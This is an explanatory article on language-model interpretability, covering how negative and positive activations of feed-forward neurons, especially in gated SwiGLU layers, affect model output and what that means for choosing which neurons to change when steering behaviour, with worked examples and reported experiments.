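# Positive and Negative Neurons: Why Controlling a Language Model's Behaviour May Require Changing Both

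## Background: neurons, activation functions and interventions

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, and each neuron computes one number, called its activation, for every token. People usually control what a model writes by retraining it or rewording the prompt, but they can also change activations directly while the model runs. To do so, they need to know which neurons to change and what values to give them.

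Suppose a researcher wants a model to write in French. She records the model's activations on French texts and on texts in other languages, and finds some neurons whose values rise with French and others whose values fall. The obvious intervention is to raise the neurons in the first group. Whether she should also lower those in the second depends on how activations, particularly low or negative ones, affect the rest of the model.

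### The residual stream and the feed-forward layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, with hundreds of entries in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. The vector goes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total, the starting vector plus everything added so far, the residual stream. Because layers only add to the stream, a contribution stays there unless a later layer adds its opposite. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the more probable it is as the next token.

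Two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's. Feed-forward layers, also known as MLPs, work on each token's vector separately, and "neuron" usually means a unit inside one of them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the output of a feed-forward layer as a sum with one term per neuron. Leaving out constant (bias) terms, neuron $i$ computes

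$$a_i = f(w_{\text{in},i} \cdot x)$$

and the whole layer adds this to the stream:

$$\sum_i a_i \, w_{\text{out},i}$$

Here $x$ is the current vector (most models rescale it first), $f$ is an activation function, and $w_{\text{in},i}$ and $w_{\text{out},i}$ are two vectors learned in training and fixed afterwards. The dot product $w_{\text{in},i} \cdot x$ is large and positive when $x$ points in the same direction as $w_{\text{in},i}$, zero when the two are perpendicular, and negative when they point in opposite directions. Researchers therefore say that a neuron "reads" one direction in the stream, $w_{\text{in},i}$, and "writes" another, $w_{\text{out},i}$. Geva and colleagues studied a fairly small model with 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each, which gives 65,536 such pairs of vectors.

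The output vector $w_{\text{out},i}$ never changes while the model runs, so a neuron can affect the rest of the model only through the number $a_i$. If $a_i$ is 2, the neuron adds two copies of the output vector to the stream. If $a_i$ is 0, it adds nothing. If $a_i$ is −2, it subtracts two copies.

So a negative activation is not a weaker form of a positive one. It pushes the stream the other way, and can push just as hard. Suppose that one unit of some neuron's output vector raises the score of the word "bonjour" by 0.1. At an activation of 2 the neuron raises that score by 0.2, and at −2 it lowers it by 0.2. Now suppose another neuron has an output vector that lowers the score of "bonjour" by 0.1 per unit. At −2 this neuron raises the score by 0.2. (These are only the direct effects. Later layers also read the changed stream and react to it.)

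### What values can a neuron take?

The range of $a_i$ depends on the activation function. Without one, a feed-forward layer would amount to a single matrix multiplication, so every transformer has some $f$ that bends the line. The original transformer used the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. Writing $z$ for the dot product that goes in:

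$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

A ReLU neuron can add its output vector or stay silent. It can never subtract.

Later models replaced ReLU with smoother functions. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, started from the idea of multiplying each input at random by either 1 or 0, with a better chance of a 1 for larger inputs. Their function is the average result of that procedure:

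$$\text{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a close relative for programs that learn to play Tetris and Atari games:

$$\text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Many papers call the same function Swish, the name it has in *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017).

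For large inputs of either sign, GELU and SiLU nearly agree with ReLU. They differ from it around zero, as a few rounded values make clear:

| $z$ | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | −0.0001 | −0.07 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| −1.28 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.28 |
| −0.75 | 0 | −0.17 | −0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 2.86 |

SiLU has a minimum of about −0.28 at an input of about −1.28, as Elfwing and colleagues noted. GELU has a minimum of about −0.17 at an input of about −0.75, which *GELU Activation Function in Deep Learning* (2023) derives by finding where the slope is zero. Both functions approach zero as the input falls further below these points, so a neuron's activation is most negative when its input is only mildly negative.

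The reasons for adopting the dip had little to do with what a negative activation might mean. A ReLU neuron whose input is negative on every text has a slope of zero on all of them, so training can no longer adjust it (a "dying ReLU"). GELU and SiLU keep some slope below zero. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports that model builders adopted the smooth functions mainly because they help training in this way. The dip is also shallow in a plain feed-forward layer. A SiLU neuron can add its output vector ten or twenty times over but can subtract at most 0.28 of it, so it was reasonable to guess that such a small amount could be ignored.

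### Gated layers

That guess is much harder to defend for the models that people use now, because their feed-forward layers are gated. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, gave each neuron two input vectors in place of one. The neuron computes both dot products, passes only one of them (the gate) through the activation function, and multiplies the results. With SiLU as the activation function this design goes by the name SwiGLU, and a single neuron adds the following to the stream:

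$$\text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x)\; w_{\text{down}}$$

The activation $a$ is the product of the first two factors, and $w_{\text{down}}$ is the output vector. Replacing SiLU with GELU gives GEGLU. Each neuron now has three vectors instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the layers the same size. Shazeer did not explain why gating should help and credited it to "divine benevolence". The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families later adopted SwiGLU (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026), and Google's Gemma models use GEGLU.

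The factor $w_{\text{up}} \cdot x$ matters for the French example because no activation function is applied to it, so it can take any value of either sign. If the gate's dot product is 3 and the up product is −2, the activation is 2.86 × −2, or about −5.7, and the layer subtracts about 5.7 times the output vector. The floor of −0.28 still applies to the gate factor but not to the neuron's activation. A negative gate can also produce a positive activation. If the gate product is −1.28 and the up product is −2, the activation is −0.28 × −2, or about +0.56. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, say that the same gated neuron can add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another.

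Gating also means that a researcher could reasonably record any of several numbers as a neuron's value. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for inspecting gated neurons, stores four: the gate's dot product, the gate after the activation function, the up product, and the final activation. Someone who records only the gate after SiLU will never see a value below −0.28 and cannot tell whether the neuron added or subtracted its output vector. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), working on models with plain GELU layers, used the value after the activation function because the model multiplies the output vector by that value. By the same reasoning, the final activation is the natural choice in a gated layer, though not every study uses it.

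Names also vary between papers, with Gerstner and Schütze writing "in" and "out" where others write "up" and "down". Ungated models apply the activation function to the up product, but gated models apply it to the gate product instead. A "pre-activation" is the dot product before the activation function, so in a gated model it is the gate product.

### Observing a neuron and intervening on it

The researcher's two lists of neurons come from observation. She knows that the values of certain neurons rise or fall with French text, and she can rank the neurons by how reliably this happens, commonly with a score called average precision. She does not yet know whether any of them helps make the model write French. French texts contain accented letters and different function words, and they probably mention Paris more often than other texts do. A neuron's value may rise with French text because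 the neuron responds to accents in the prompt, even if it has no noticeable influence on the language of the reply.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives two reasons why deleting a neuron that tracks the right property might change very little. Earlier layers may already have computed the property, so that the neuron only responds to it, or other neurons may do the same job and compensate for its loss. The same doubts apply to neurons whose activations fall on French text. One might write English words into the residual stream, so that lowering its activation would make French output more likely. Another might only respond to English words in the input, which French texts lack. These two neurons could look identical in the recorded activations.

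To tell them apart, the researcher has to intervene. She runs the model, overwrites the neuron's value partway through, lets the remaining layers run, and compares the output with what the model would have written without the change. Three kinds of overwriting are common.

- **Clamping** replaces a neuron's value with a fixed number, usually its typical value when the target behaviour (here, writing in French) is present.
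- **Zeroing** replaces the value with 0.
- **Mean patching** replaces the value with the neuron's average over a chosen set of texts.

Terminology varies. Kong and colleagues, for instance, use "clamping" to mean setting negative pre-activations to 0 and leaving positive ones unchanged.

All of these do the same thing to the stream. If the neuron's own value is $a$ and the researcher puts $a'$ in its place, the stream changes by

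$$(a' - a)\, w_{\text{out}}$$

and only the difference counts. Zeroing a neuron that stands at 3 removes three copies of its output vector. Zeroing one that stands at −3 *adds* three copies, so that "switching off" a neuron with a negative value in fact raises it. Or take a neuron that typically stands at −0.2 on English text and −1.5 on French. Clamping it to −1.5 while the model answers an English prompt subtracts about 1.3 further copies of the output vector. That is a sizeable push, about as large as the one from a neuron that goes from 0.2 to 1.5, if their output vectors are equally long. How the later layers respond to the push is something the formula cannot predict, and the researcher has to look at what the model writes.

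### Why early work looked at high values

Much research has looked only at neurons' highest activations, which made sense when the practice began. Geva and colleagues studied a ReLU model, where an activation is zero or positive by construction, and they describe it as a "non-negative coefficient". To find out what a neuron responded to, they collected the 25 text passages with the highest dot products and asked graduate students what the passages had in common. There is little to learn from the lowest activations in a ReLU model. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) documents that most neurons in a trained network are at exactly zero on any one input, and the texts that leave a neuron at zero need not have anything in common.

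*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports that earlier research on image models also explained neurons using only their exceptionally high activations, although the algorithms did not require this.

Researchers continued this practice with models that didn't use ReLU. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 explain each neuron in GPT-2 from the texts that activated it most strongly, and OpenAI published the results for all 307,200 neurons. GPT-2 uses GELU, so its neurons can have slightly negative activations. Some later pipelines discard negative values. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, converts activations to a scale from 0 to 10 and maps every negative value to 0. Gerstner and Schütze quote earlier researchers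 who considered GELU "essentially the same activation as a ReLU". This is a fair approximation of the curve's shape, but it doesn't cover gated layers, where the second factor can make activations as large in the negative direction as in the positive. There is also now evidence that models use even the curve's shallow dip below zero.

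## What "positive" and "negative" can mean for a neuron

A researcher who calls a neuron "negative" for French could mean that its activation is below zero on French text, that its activation is lower on French text than on other text, or that raising its activation makes the model less likely to write French. Papers often use "positive" and "negative" for all three properties, although a neuron can be positive in one sense and negative in another.

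The *activation sign* is the sign of the neuron's activation, here averaged over French texts. The *correlation sign* is positive if the neuron's values are higher on French texts than on other texts, whether those values are positive or negative. Researchers can find both signs by recording activations. The *effect sign* is positive if slightly increasing the activation raises the scores of French words. To find it, a researcher has to intervene on the neuron or compute a gradient, which estimates the result of a very small intervention.

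Here are five invented neurons. The last column gives the change in the scores of French words for each unit added to the activation.

| Neuron | Average on French | Average on other texts | Activation sign | Correlation sign | Effect per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | positive | positive | +0.3 |
| B | −0.1 | −0.25 | negative | positive | +0.4 |
| C | −1.5 | −0.2 | negative | negative | −0.3 |
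| D | 1.5 | 0.2 | positive | positive | −0.2 |
| E | 0.4 | 1.8 | positive | negative | 0 |

Neuron A is what most people mean by a French neuron. Neuron B's activation is always negative but closer to zero on French text, so it correlates positively with French. Neuron C might have an output vector that promotes English words. On French text the neuron subtracts that vector, which helps French. Neuron D's activation rises on French text, but the neuron works against French. Neuron E merely responds to English words in the prompt.

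Neurons like B exist in real models. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full spread of each neuron's values, taken from the gate after the activation function, across seven languages, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B. Of the neurons that separate one language from the other six, some are positive only for that language, some are negative only for that language, and some have the same sign for all seven but clearly different values for one. Earlier methods counted how often a neuron's value was above zero, which works for neurons that are positive in a single language but misses a neuron like B, whose count is zero in every language. Most of the neurons specific to English had a negative average on English text.

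### Reversing a gated neuron

In a gated layer, the correlation sign can depend on an arbitrary feature of the weights. Take a gated neuron, replace $w_{\text{up}}$ with $-w_{\text{up}}$ and $w_{\text{down}}$ with $-w_{\text{down}}$, and leave $w_{\text{gate}}$ alone. The vector that it adds to the residual stream becomes

$$\text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(-w_{\text{up}} \cdot x)\,(-w_{\text{down}}) = \text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x)\; w_{\text{down}}$$

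The two minus signs cancel for every input $x$. The neuron adds exactly the same vector as before, so the layer's output is the same, every later layer receives the same input, and the model gives every token the same score. (If the up product includes a bias, its sign has to change too.) But the activation is the product of only the first two factors, and it has changed sign:

$$a' = \text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(-w_{\text{up}} \cdot x) = -a$$

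For example, if the original neuron has an activation of −5.7, the reversed neuron has an activation of +5.7 and adds 5.7 times the opposite vector.

Gerstner and Schütze list this symmetry among the basic properties of gated neurons. It is the case $c = -1$ of a more general rule that multiplying $w_{\text{up}}$ by any nonzero number $c$ and dividing $w_{\text{down}}$ by $c$ leaves the output unchanged. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves this for positive $c$. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) states it for any invertible diagonal matrix, which amounts to a separate nonzero factor for each neuron. Each neuron can be reversed independently, so a layer with $n$ neurons has $2^n$ equivalent versions, and $n$ is 14,336 in a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

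Suppose neuron C is gated and its averages in the table, −1.5 on French and −0.2 elsewhere, come from the gate-times-up product. After a reversal they are 1.5 and 0.2. The correlation changes from negative to positive, and the effect per unit from −0.3 to +0.3. A rule that keeps only positively correlated neurons would discard C from the first model and keep it in the second, although C has the same function in both and the two models write identical text.

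A trained model is about equally likely to end up with either version. Training starts from random weights, usually drawn from a distribution that is symmetric about zero, so a neuron and its reversal are equally likely starting points. Kim shows that when the up weights are multiplied by $c$ and the down weights are divided by $c$, their gradients scale by $1/c$ and $c$ respectively. For $c = -1$ both factors are −1, so each step of gradient descent on the reversed neuron is the step on the original with its sign flipped. We would therefore expect about half of the neurons that track French at the product to have lower values on French.

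The available counts are consistent with this. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* reports that gate activations are positive only about 25% of the time, while the gate-times-up products are positive about 50% of the time. These are totals over all neurons, so they would also be consistent with a model in which half the neurons are nearly always positive and the other half nearly always negative. Individual neurons seem to vary. In Gerstner and Schütze's case studies, a neuron's largest activation in one direction was often much bigger than its largest in the other. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that strong positive and strong negative activations were about equally common.

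Shabalin and Piotrowski dealt with the problem by treating every gated neuron as two features, one for each activation sign. Strong activations nearly always occur when the gate product is positive, so the sign of the up product determines the sign of the activation. Strong positive activations come from inputs along $w_{\text{gate}} + w_{\text{up}}$, and strong negative ones from inputs along $w_{\text{gate}} - w_{\text{up}}$. These two directions are roughly perpendicular. A reversal swaps them, which only changes which feature is called positive and which is called negative.

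They also needed a score that did not depend on the sign convention when comparing neurons with the features of transcoders, which are separately trained sparse approximations of feed-forward layers. They used the AUC to measure how well a neuron's value predicted whether a feature was active. The AUC is the probability that the value is higher at a random token where the feature is active than at a random token where it is not. Reversing the neuron's sign turns an AUC of 0.98 into 0.02, which is equally informative, so they reported the larger of the AUC and 1 minus the AUC. For features whose weights closely matched a single neuron's, the median score was at least 0.977.

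Although the choice of sign is a convention, the two ends of a neuron's range are not interchangeable. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a gated neuron with activations of around 2.7 on code containing comparison operators and on a formal passage about subtraction. The same neuron reaches −4.5 on phrases about time, such as a statement that something did not happen until 1817. Reversing the signs would make the activations on time phrases positive, but the neuron would still push the residual stream one way for comparison and subtraction and the opposite way for time. A researcher who looked only at this neuron's positive activations would miss the time phrases.

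The symmetry also doesn't prove that a researcher needs to change both groups. Even if the positively correlated neurons are an arbitrary half of the useful ones, changing them alone might be enough to make a model write in French.

### Where the symmetry fails

The argument applies only to activations recorded at the gate-times-up product. The reversal doesn't affect the gate's value after SiLU, because $w_{\text{gate}}$ stays the same. Reversing $w_{\text{gate}}$ itself would change the layer's output. SiLU(3) is 2.86 and SiLU(−3) is −0.14, so an open gate would become almost shut, and no change of sign elsewhere could make up for that. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that multiplying the gate weights alone by a positive factor also changes the output.

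A positive correlation at the gate means that the gate tends to be more open on French text. When it is wide open, the up product gets a large multiplier, and the neuron can add or subtract a lot of its output vector. A negative correlation means that the gate tends to be lower on French text, where the neuron is usually closer to shut. Neurons in this second group can still matter, because a gate that shuts on French text removes a contribution that the neuron makes on other texts, and that contribution could be what keeps the model writing English.

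Plain feed-forward layers, which have no gate, also lack the symmetry if they use ReLU or GELU. A plain neuron adds $f(z)\,w_{\text{out}}$, where $z$ is the dot product of its input vector with the layer's input. Reversing both of the neuron's vectors gives $f(-z)\,(-w_{\text{out}})$, which is the same only if $f$ is odd, meaning $f(-z) = -f(z)$. The hyperbolic tangent is odd, and *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes the sign-flip symmetry that results from this property. ReLU and GELU are not odd. At $z = 3$, a ReLU neuron adds $3\,w_{\text{out}}$ and its reversal adds nothing, while a GELU neuron adds about $3.00\,w_{\text{out}}$ and its reversal about $0.004\,w_{\text{out}}$. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) notes that a GELU layer also lacks the symmetry under positive rescaling that a ReLU layer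 has.

The two signs also have different ranges in a plain layer, because the activation function limits how far a neuron can fall below zero but not how far it can rise. If a neuron in GPT-2 is much lower on French text than on English, it has mostly gone from a positive value to near zero, so it has stopped adding its output vector. Neurons that are "higher on French" in GPT-2 therefore affect the residual stream differently from those that are "lower on French". In a gated model, at the product, the two labels may describe the same neuron with its weights written in two ways, so practices that made sense for GPT-2 need a new justification in Llama or Gemma.

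### A score that does not depend on the convention

Reversing a gated neuron flips the signs of its activation, correlation and effect, so the product of its activation and effect stays the same.

To prove this, let $m$ be a score for the target behaviour, such as the logit of "bonjour". Let $G$ be the gradient of $m$ with respect to the residual stream just after the layer, meaning a list of how fast $m$ changes with each entry of the stream. Increasing the activation $a$ by a small amount moves the stream along $w_{\text{down}}$, so

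$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a} = G \cdot w_{\text{down}}$$

The reversal leaves the stream as it was, and so $G$ is the same too. Only the output vector differs:

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a'} = G \cdot (-w_{\text{down}}) = -\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Since $a' = -a$,

$$a'\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a'} = (-a)\left(-\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right) = a\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

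The same cancellation happens for any other factor $c$, because the activation is multiplied by $c$ while its gradient is divided by $c$. Kim makes this point about products of activations and gradients in general.

Gradients alone don't offer this protection. Kim rescaled the attention weights of an ELECTRA model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, without changing its predictions. He then ranked the attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) by the size of their gradients and used the ranking to remove 22 of them from each version. The two selections differed in four heads, and the pruned models were right 50.92% and 94.84% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. The arbitrary choice here was scale, not sign, but the experiment shows how much damage a method can do when its results depend on such a choice rather than on a property of the model.

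The product of activation and gradient estimates how much the score would fall if someone set the neuron to zero. On French text, neuron C has an activation of −1.5 and a gradient of −0.3 per unit, so it contributes +0.45. Zeroing it would lower the French score, even though its activation, correlation and gradient are all negative.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used a score of this kind to find the neurons behind particular answers. They took gradients from a linear approximation of the model, and also tested integrated gradients, which average the gradient over a range of activations. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, kept the 257 neurons with the highest scores, and picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions were easy to interpret. Each neuron's label ends in a plus or a minus,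 which appears to give the sign of its activation. If so, 13 of the 23 had negative activations, although all of them had positive scores.

One of the 13, neuron 8079 in layer 23, had the highest score in a group of neurons that promote naming a capital. A search limited to positive activations would have missed it. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 similar questions. They could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases by changing this neuron alone.

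The score depends on the baseline, the value the neuron's activation is compared with. Neuron B, for example, averages −0.1 on French and −0.25 on other texts, with an effect of +0.4 per unit of activation. Compared with zero, it contributes −0.1 × 0.4, or −0.04, and so counts slightly against French. Compared with its average on other texts, it contributes 0.15 × 0.4, or +0.06, and so counts in favour of French. Both answers are right, because zeroing the neuron would help French a little, and so would moving it from −0.25 to −0.1. Flipping the signs of both the activation and the effect would leave each score unchanged. Arora and colleagues used the activation on a contrasting prompt as the baseline when they had matched pairs, and zero when they did not.

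### Enrichment and depletion neurons

The activation of neuron D in the table rises with French, but the neuron pushes the model away from French. Gerstner and Schütze looked for neurons like this using only the weights, by measuring the cosine similarity between $w_{\text{up}}$ and $w_{\text{down}}$. This is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If the cosine is clearly positive, the neuron adds more of the direction it detects, and they call it an enrichment neuron. If it is clearly negative, the neuron removes some of that direction, and they call it a depletion neuron.

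Suppose a direction in the stream represents French, $w_{\text{up}}$ and $w_{\text{down}}$ both point along it, and the gate is open. If French is present, the activation is positive and the neuron adds more French. If the opposite of French is present, the activation is negative and the neuron subtracts French, which again strengthens what was there. Reversing $w_{\text{down}}$ makes the neuron weaken what was there in both cases. So in this simple picture, the correlation and effect signs agree for an enrichment neuron, as they do for A and C, and disagree for a depletion neuron, as they do for D. Changing the sign convention reverses both $w_{\text{up}}$ and $w_{\text{down}}$, so their cosine and the classification stay the same. The cosine between $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{down}}$ does change sign, so Gerstner and Schütze use only its absolute value.

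The gate adds more classes. If it reads a direction unrelated to the other two vectors, the neuron is a *conditional* enrichment or depletion neuron. For instance, a conditional enrichment neuron might strengthen the word "review" only when the stream also indicates that a verb should come next. Neurons whose output vector lines up with the gate but not with $w_{\text{up}}$ are "proportional change" neurons, and those whose output lines up with neither are "orthogonal output" neurons. A cosine counts as nonzero if its absolute value is above 0.5.

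Gerstner and Schütze applied this to 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In every model, the median cosine between $w_{\text{up}}$ and $w_{\text{down}}$ was positive in the early layers and negative at the end. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons wrote to a direction that they also read, rising to half in layers 7 to 11, and more than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. Depletion neurons appeared mostly in the last few layers. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the earlier layers add related information to a concept (for example, Dublin to Ireland) and that the last ones remove information that isn't needed to predict the next word. They left testing this to later work. The pattern may also be specific to gated models, since earlier research on GPT-2 found depletion-type neurons mainly in the earlier layers.

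If this account is right, correlation is a less reliable guide to a neuron's effect near the end of a gated model. Clamping neuron D to its usual value on French text raises it from 0.2 to 1.5, which lowers the scores of French words by 0.26. A researcher who clamps a large group of French neurons may well include some that lower these scores.

A neuron's weights don't determine its behaviour in every context, though. One depletion neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B has an output vector that points away from the word "again", so positive activations suppress the word and negative ones promote it. Many of its strongest positive activations come at punctuation marks where the next word is "meanwhile" or "instead", and Gerstner and Schütze think the neuron may be stopping "again" from competing with them. After "once", where "again" would be a natural continuation, the gate product is slightly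 negative and the up product is positive. The activation is then slightly negative, so the depletion neuron makes "again", the word it detects, more likely.

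## Whether negative activations do any work

The large negative activations of gated neurons can clearly matter. It is less clear whether the small negative outputs of GELU and SiLU do. These outputs are the only source of negative activations in a plain layer, and they reverse the sign of the activation in a gated one. Trained models may use these outputs, or the outputs may just be a side effect of choosing functions that train well.

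### Can a model do without the dip?

Models trained without the activation function's negative dip seem to do about as well. In *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023), a 1.3-billion-parameter language model performed very similarly when trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens with ReLU, SiLU or GELU. Where GELU or SiLU did slightly better, training the ReLU model slightly longer could close the gap.

The dip can also be removed after training. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) replaced GELU with ReLU in small trained models, then trained them for one more pass through the data. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and in MaxViT-Tiny, an image classifier, it fell only from 70.30% to 70.15%. The proposed explanation is that training pushes most pre-activations so far below zero that GELU's output is already close to zero, so switching to ReLU changes little.

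In both experiments, though, the weights could adapt to the new function. Someone who wants to control an existing model needs to know whether that model uses the dip, which it may do even if another model could manage without it. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* shows the same difference at the other end of the curve, where SiLU keeps rising with its input. Removing this part from a trained model with 30 million parameters raised its loss by 0.96, which multiplies its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by about 2.6. But a model trained from the start with a gate that falls back to zero for large inputs came within about 0.1% of the SwiGLU model's loss.

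### How a negative gate reverses a neuron

The depletion neuron that makes "again" more likely after "once" is a good example of the dip's effect. It is neuron 9634 in layer 31 of OLMo-7B, which Gerstner and Schütze write as 31.9634. Its output vector $w_{\text{down}}$ points away from "again", so negative activations promote the word.

The cosine similarity between $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{down}}$ is 0.72, so the gate also points away from "again" and opens when the residual stream counts against the word. The cosine between $w_{\text{up}}$ and $w_{\text{down}}$ is −0.85, so the up product is positive when the stream favours "again". Here are four cases with invented dot products:

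| The stream | Gate product | After SiLU | Up product | Activation | Effect on "again" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| counts against "again" | 2 | 1.76 | −2 | −3.5 | more likely |
| has evidence both ways | 2 | 1.76 | 2 | 3.5 | less likely |
| weakly favours "again" | −1 | −0.27 | 2 | −0.54 | slightly more likely |
| strongly favours "again" | −6 | −0.01 | 6 | −0.09 | almost none |

The first two rows would look much the same with a ReLU gate, because the gate is open in both. The third row corresponds to the context after "once", where a ReLU gate would be exactly zero and the neuron would do nothing. The SiLU gate is slightly negative there, so a neuron that normally weakens whatever it detects strengthens it instead.

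This reversal isn't specific to "again". Gerstner and Schütze point out that conditional enrichment and depletion neurons swap roles whenever the gate is weakly negative. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) similarly note in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* that if a neuron's gate is usually slightly below zero, its average effect can have the opposite sign from the one its weights suggest.

Gerstner and Schütze worked this out from the neuron's weights and its activations on 20 million tokens of OLMo's training text. They did not test whether setting the negative gate values to zero made "again" less likely, and they chose neurons they expected to be easy to interpret. So the case study explains how the dip can reverse a neuron's effect, but it can't show how much the model's output depends on such reversals.

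### Finding Wasserstein neurons

Kong and colleagues did run that kind of intervention, on a group of neurons that Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2024) had found to be unusually important in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*. In that earlier work, they noticed that a neuron's dot products, collected over many tokens, usually form a rough bell curve, but that a few neurons have very different distributions, for example with several separate peaks.

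To measure the difference, they rescale each neuron's values to have mean 0 and variance 1 and compute the Wasserstein distance to a standard normal distribution:

$$W_1 = \int_0^1 \left|F^{-1}(q) - \Phi^{-1}(q)\right| dq$$

Here $F^{-1}(q)$ is the value below which a fraction $q$ of the neuron's rescaled values fall, and $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is the corresponding value for the normal distribution. To estimate the distance, you could sort the rescaled values, sort an equally large sample from a normal distribution, and average the gaps between the two lists. An ordinary neuron in Llama-2-7B had a distance of 0.050, and an unusual one had 0.524. The neurons with the largest distances are the Wasserstein neurons.

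Neurons with a high Wasserstein distance also tend to give very different values to similar inputs. A dot product can do this if the small difference between the inputs lies along the neuron's weight vector. Sawmya and colleagues measure this tendency with a "mapping difficulty" score. They divide the distance between the neuron's values for two inputs by the distance between the input vectors, after rescaling both, and average the result over many pairs. In most layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the top 1% of neurons by Wasserstein distance and the top 1% by mapping difficulty largely overlap.

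Models depend heavily on their Wasserstein neurons. When Sawmya and colleagues deleted many of the weights of the top 3% in Llama-3-8B, performance fell much further than when they did the same to random neurons.

None of this is specific to negative values, since a distribution and its mirror image have the same Wasserstein distance. But Kong and colleagues found that in GELU and SiLU models the irregularities lie mostly below zero, which is less true of OPT, a ReLU model. They examined neuron 5176 in the second feed-forward layer of Pythia 1.4B, a plain GELU model. Eight of the ten pairs of tokens that it separated most had negative dot products for both tokens. One pair was "for" and "the". The difference remains after GELU because the function dips lowest for mildly negative inputs.

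### Removing the negative values

The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen3 8B Base, all of which have SwiGLU layers. In every layer, Kong and colleagues took the 1% of neurons with the largest Wasserstein distances at the gate, which is about 143 neurons in a Llama layer. They replaced each chosen neuron's gate product $g$ with

$$g' = \max(g, 0)$$

and left the rest of the model alone. Since SiLU(0) is 0, the neuron now adds nothing to the stream whenever its gate product would have been negative.

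The intervention acts on all negative gates, including those that give a positive activation because the up product is also negative. It doesn't change the large negative activations that come from an open gate. The experiment therefore tests whether the model uses the part of SiLU below zero, not whether it uses negative activations in general.

Kong and colleagues ran two controls. The first applied the same change to an equal number of random neurons, and was repeated with ten random selections. The second applied it to the neurons with the *smallest* Wasserstein distances, adding more of them until the model's perplexity rose by as much as in the main experiment. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and a perplexity of 6.5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.5 equally likely tokens. The second control matters more because a badly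 damaged model might fail a grammar test whichever neurons were changed.

Changing 2% of neurons in Llama and Mistral, or 5% in Qwen3, doubled perplexity when those neurons were Wasserstein neurons. With randomly chosen neurons, it took about 20% of neurons in Qwen3, 50% in Mistral and 35% or 40% in Llama (the paper gives both figures) to match the damage from changing 1% of Wasserstein neurons.

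They then tested grammar with BLiMP and TSE, two collections of sentence pairs that differ in a word or two, where only one sentence is grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. BLiMP covers a wide range of constructions. TSE concentrates on a few, including subject-verb agreement and words like "ever" that usually need a negative context. The scores are percentages:

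| Model | Test | Unchanged | 1% Wasserstein | Matched perplexity | 1% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Mistral 7B | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Mistral 7B | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
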